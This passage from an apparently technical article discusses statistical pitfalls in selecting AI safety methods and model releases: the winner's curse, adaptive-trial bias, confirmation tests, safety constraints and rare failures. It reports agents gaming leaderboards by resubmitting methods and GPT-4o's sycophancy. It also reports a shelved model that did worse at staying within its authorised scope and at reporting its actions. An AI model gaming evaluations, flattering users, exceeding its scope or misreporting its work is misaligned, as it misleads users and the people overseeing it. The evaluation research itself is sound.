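The variety of tests matters because a method optimised against one benchmark may not improve results on others. In one experiment, a team of agents optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes). Its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks that were not part of the search. Three more teams each optimised against a different test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. All three improved on their own test, but their best methods' average change on the tests they hadn't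 used was within 0.03 of zero.

The search also selected methods that reduced general ability without failing the requirement to preserve it. A method failed only if the whole confidence interval for a capability score lay below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per capability benchmark, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to be caught. The chosen methods lowered instruction-following in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer who searches through hundreds of candidates should therefore expect the winner's loss to be a large fraction of the biggest loss the check can miss, and should make such checks more precise than for a short fixed list.

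Some agents tried to exploit noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One reached the top three on its leaderboard. A rule against resubmission helps, but making many trivial changes to one method gives the same advantage without breaking the rule.

Ranking the top methods precisely may also matter less than it seems. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the failures, scoring each from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method near the middle improved on the untrained model about as much as the winner did.

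Overfitting is one possible reason, but the small models may have had little room to get safer, and four methods per failure are too few to tell. If the pattern is real, trying the top few methods on a different kind of test would be more informative than using the budget for more trials to separate them on the same benchmarks.

All of this depends on tests that measure the failure reasonably well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A hidden benchmark can expose a method that fits only the tests used in the search, but not an error that all the available tests share.

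## Confirming the winner and deciding whether to adopt it

The winner's score at the end of the trial is usually too high. This does little harm when the developer compares the candidates with one another, but it is misleading when the developer compares the winner with something outside the trial, such as the policy already in use.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 50 candidates all have a true pass rate of 0.65, and each gets 225 trials. The standard error of an observed rate is √(0.65 × 0.35/225) ≈ 0.032, and the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.25. The best-looking candidate therefore scores about 0.65 + 2.25 × 0.032 ≈ 0.72. If the current policy passes 68% of tasks, the developer would expect to gain four percentage points by switching but would lose three.

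Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The candidate with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement when true rates vary along a bell curve:

overstatement = E(K) × noise variance / √(variance of true rates + noise variance),

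where E(K) is again the expected largest of K standard normal draws. In the previous section's example of 50 candidates with 80 trials each, the winner's true rate averages 0.676, but its score averages 0.767. With eight candidates and 500 trials each, the overstatement is only 0.013.

For candidates A to H under an equal split, the winner scores about 0.703 on average and has a true rate of about 0.694. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which this score is too high. It exceeds the best candidate's true rate by 0.003 and the winner's own true rate by 0.009. The difference, 0.006, is the expected simple regret. A developer deciding whether to adopt the winner needs the 0.009 figure.

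Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much selecting the top model inflates its score on public leaderboards. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new leader's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to account for the smaller sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

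Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, the original scores were off by 2.38 points on average and the corrected scores by 0.73. Collecting more tasks reduces the overstatement slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

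The overstatement can be much larger when a search keeps reusing a small test. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points above. They also started GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, from a prompt that was already good. With 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

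### Averages from an adaptive trial

Adaptive sampling causes a separate bias, which lowers the average score of a candidate chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a two-stage experiment, adapted here to pass rates. Two candidates, both with a true pass rate of 0.70, get 100 trials each. The one ahead then gets 180 more, and the other gets 20.

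After the first stage, the leader averages 0.726 and the other candidate 0.674, but new trials average 0.70 for both. The leader gets 180 new trials, which offset most of its early good luck and lower its average to 0.709. The other candidate gets only 20, too few to offset much of its bad luck, so its average rises only to 0.678. Each candidate leads half the time, so the mean of its final average over many repetitions is 0.694 instead of 0.70.

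Dividing each score by the probability of that assignment removes this bias, as it did for human audits. But the 20 late trials then count as much as the first 100, which makes the estimate noisy. Hadad and colleagues add two refinements. For each trial t, they compute

value(t) = m + (score − m) / e(t) if the trial tested the candidate, and m if it did not,

where m is the candidate's average so far and e(t) is the probability that the rule would test it. They then take a weighted average of these values. One simple choice makes the weights proportional to √e(t), so that trials with a low probability count for less and every trial contributes equally to the variance.

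| Method | Weight of the second stage if the candidate was ahead | Same, if it was behind | Average estimate (true rate 0.70) | Standard deviation if it was behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 64% | 17% | 0.694 | 0.036 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 50% | 50% | 0.700 | 0.055 |
| Weights proportional to √e(t) | 57% | 31% | 0.697 | 0.041 |

The estimate's small remaining bias disappears in large experiments, and the estimate approximately follows a bell curve, so ordinary confidence intervals around it work. In simulations with three candidates, ordinary intervals around the plain average missed the true value far too often when the candidates were equal or nearly equal.

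The method requires known assignment probabilities that never reach zero or shrink too quickly. It therefore suits Thompson sampling or exploration sampling with a minimum share for each candidate, but not UCB, which makes no random choices, or elimination rules, which stop testing some candidates. For such rules, Hadad and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however the rule assigns trials but are often wide.

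Correcting for adaptive sampling doesn't remove the winner's curse, because the developer still picks the candidate with the highest estimate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs valid confidence intervals for a winner, even when the candidates' scores are correlated. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets shorter intervals than existing methods by adding some randomness to the selection. These corrections are useful when no more trials are possible. Otherwise, testing the winner again is simpler.

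### A confirmation test on fresh items

Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, describe an experiment in two phases. An adaptive rule picks a finalist, and an ordinary randomised comparison then tests it against the current version. For the running example, the procedure could be:

1. Before the trial, reserve 1,000 of the 4,000 trials, along with items that neither the candidates nor the people designing them have seen.
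2. Write down the lead that the finalist needs and any other requirements it must meet.
3. Choose one finalist with the remaining 3,000 trials.
4. Test the finalist and the current policy on the same 500 fresh items, under deployment conditions and with audited scores.
5. Adopt the finalist if it meets the conditions from step 2, and otherwise keep the current policy. Use only the fresh items to estimate how good it is.

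The reserve makes the selection slightly less accurate. Under Khair and Komiyama's schedule, the chance of confusing A with B in the final rises from 5% to about 8% on separate items, or from 0.5% to 1.2% on shared items with a correlation of 0.6.

The table shows what the reserve can detect if the current policy's pass rate is 0.65 and the test allows a 5% chance of adopting a finalist that is no better.

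| Confirmation test, 500 trials per policy | Observed lead needed | True lead it detects 80% of the time | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 0.049 | 0.074 | 52% | 16% |
| Shared items, correlation 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 85% | 28% |

A reserve of 1,000 trials can therefore confirm an improvement of about five points but will usually miss a two-point improvement. These figures also assume that the developer can afford correct grades for all 1,000 answers. At the prices in the section on judges, 1,000 judge scores cost as much as 50 human reviews, so audits need their own budget.

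A 5% test may be too strict for this decision. If switching is free and the finalist is as likely to be better as worse, the developer should adopt whichever policy scores higher on the fresh items. The required lead should be larger when most proposed changes are harmful, as most rewrites after the first were in the experiments by Hu and Tang. For one candidate measured on fresh items, they give the rule

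required lead = average harm of a change × noise variance / variance of the true effects.

Suppose past finalists were on average 0.02 worse than the policy they would have replaced, with a standard deviation of 0.03. On 500 shared items, the required lead is then about 0.008. If switching is only worthwhile for a true gain of at least 0.01, the required lead rises to about 0.022, still less than the 0.031 needed to pass the 5% test.

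The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, because someone who sees a lead of 0.02 can easily find reasons why 0.02 is enough. Trying a second finalist after the first one fails also raises the chance of adopting a policy that is no better than the current one. If three such finalists each get a separate 5% test, the chance of adopting one of them is about 14%.

Confirmation gives a more accurate estimate, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picked a rewrite on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items in total, runs under this rule ended 1.6 points below runs that kept any apparent improvement, although the difference could be due to chance. Each half had only eight items, which were reused in every round, so this result is weak evidence about a single test on 500 fresh items. In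 the same study, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still about as large as a typical gain.

The confirmation test needs audited scores as well as fresh items, because fresh items don't help if the scoring is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on past data and the analyst evaluates the choice on separate data, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. The analyst picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome, but data there are sparse and the model is badly wrong. A judge can cause the same problem: if B won because the judge over-scores its style, B will win again on new items with the same judge.

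### Requirements that a high average cannot offset

Some faults should rule out a candidate however well it does otherwise. Best feasible arm identification adds such limits to the problem. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) defines the goal as finding the option with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a threshold. If a developer requires a policy to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, and A refuses 93% while B refuses 97%, B is the right choice even though A has the higher pass rate.

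Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, adapt Successive Rejects to this problem. Each candidate has several attributes, and the mean of every attribute must exceed a threshold. In each phase, their rule divides the trials among three tasks:

- Just over half go equally to all attributes, to estimate each candidate's overall average.
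- About a quarter go to attributes close to the threshold, to expose candidates that have a high average but break a limit.
- The rest go to attributes that currently look too low, so that bad luck doesn't eliminate a candidate that meets the limits.

At the end of each phase, the rule ranks candidates that appear to meet every limit by their average, and all others by their worst attribute. It then eliminates the lowest-ranked candidate. If the last remaining candidate still appears to break a limit, the rule recommends no candidate.

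In one simulation, nine candidates each averaged 0.74 but scored 0.49 on one attribute, below the required minimum of 0.5, and the tenth scored 0.70 on everything. The new rule found the tenth much more reliably than a version of Successive Rejects that used the same ranking but no targeted trials. When all the candidates clearly met the minimums, Successive Rejects did slightly better because it used no trials to check whether they did.

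If the developer measures safety and performance in separate tests, it can reject a candidate for being unsafe or for performing worse than another, whichever is easier to show. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) proposes a fixed-confidence rule that rejects candidates this way, using the example of a drug that must be potent but not toxic. In the refusal example, testing A on 500 harmful requests would have a 96% chance of showing that it is unsafe, while showing that B has a lower pass rate than A takes thousands of trials.

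The plan should include the option of adopting none of the candidates from the start, because the standard bandit model always returns one, even if all of them are unsafe or worse than the current policy. The developer also has to decide whether to require evidence that a candidate is worse before rejecting it, or evidence that it is not much worse before adopting it. With 500 shared items, a test that blocks a candidate only when it is significantly worse than the current policy would miss a true drop of three points about half the time. Requiring evidence that any drop is smaller than a stated limit is safer. With a limit of five points, a candidate exactly as good as the current policy would pass about 84% of the time.

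Requiring a candidate to pass several tests can also favour the wrong one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one candidate is slightly better than the current version on two measures. Another is much better on one measure but slightly worse on the other, where its results are very noisy. The second candidate passes both tests 30% of the time and the first only 19%, because noise can make the second look better on the measure where it is actually worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the candidate with the highest chance of passing on its weakest measure. In this example that is the first candidate, with a 44% chance against 30% for the second.

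### Failures too rare for the trial to show

Severe failures may be so rare that the whole budget is too small to rule them out. If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit after n trials without a failure. With 4,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,300. A policy that fails once in 10,000 tasks would complete 4,000 trials without a failure 67% of the time.

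Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials of the same policy without a failure. The developer in the example has far fewer trials for each policy because they are divided among eight candidates. If the finalist completes 500 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million tasks.

Such failures can outweigh the differences that the trial was designed to measure. If one severe failure is as bad as 1,000 ordinary ones, severe failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 do as much harm as a drop of ten percentage points in the pass rate. That drop is more than three times A's lead over B, and the trial would probably not detect severe failures at that rate.

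Testing the situations where failures are likely is much more efficient. Suppose severe failures can happen only when a user asks the policy to delete files, which makes up 1% of its tasks. After 300 such tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for those tasks and therefore 1 in 10,000 overall. The overall limit depends on knowing where failures can occur, because the 300 trials put no limit on failures in other tasks.

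### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results on the company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small randomised comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began fully reverting to the previous version three days later.

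This failure came from what the comparison measured, and a larger comparison would probably have made it worse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the comparison relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it had little chance of exposing a model that had learned to please its raters. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, adds that the company had given too much weight to immediate reactions and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI now commits to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user comparisons look good, which makes these behaviours requirements rather than parts of an average.

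In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

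Greater capability did not make up for these results, and OpenAI adopted none of the candidates and kept its existing models. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is also a practical way to set a safety requirement, because both can run on the same test scenarios and no one has to agree on an acceptable failure rate. But a model can pass this comparison and still be unsafe if its predecessor was unsafe, so the developer also needs an absolute limit for the most serious failures.
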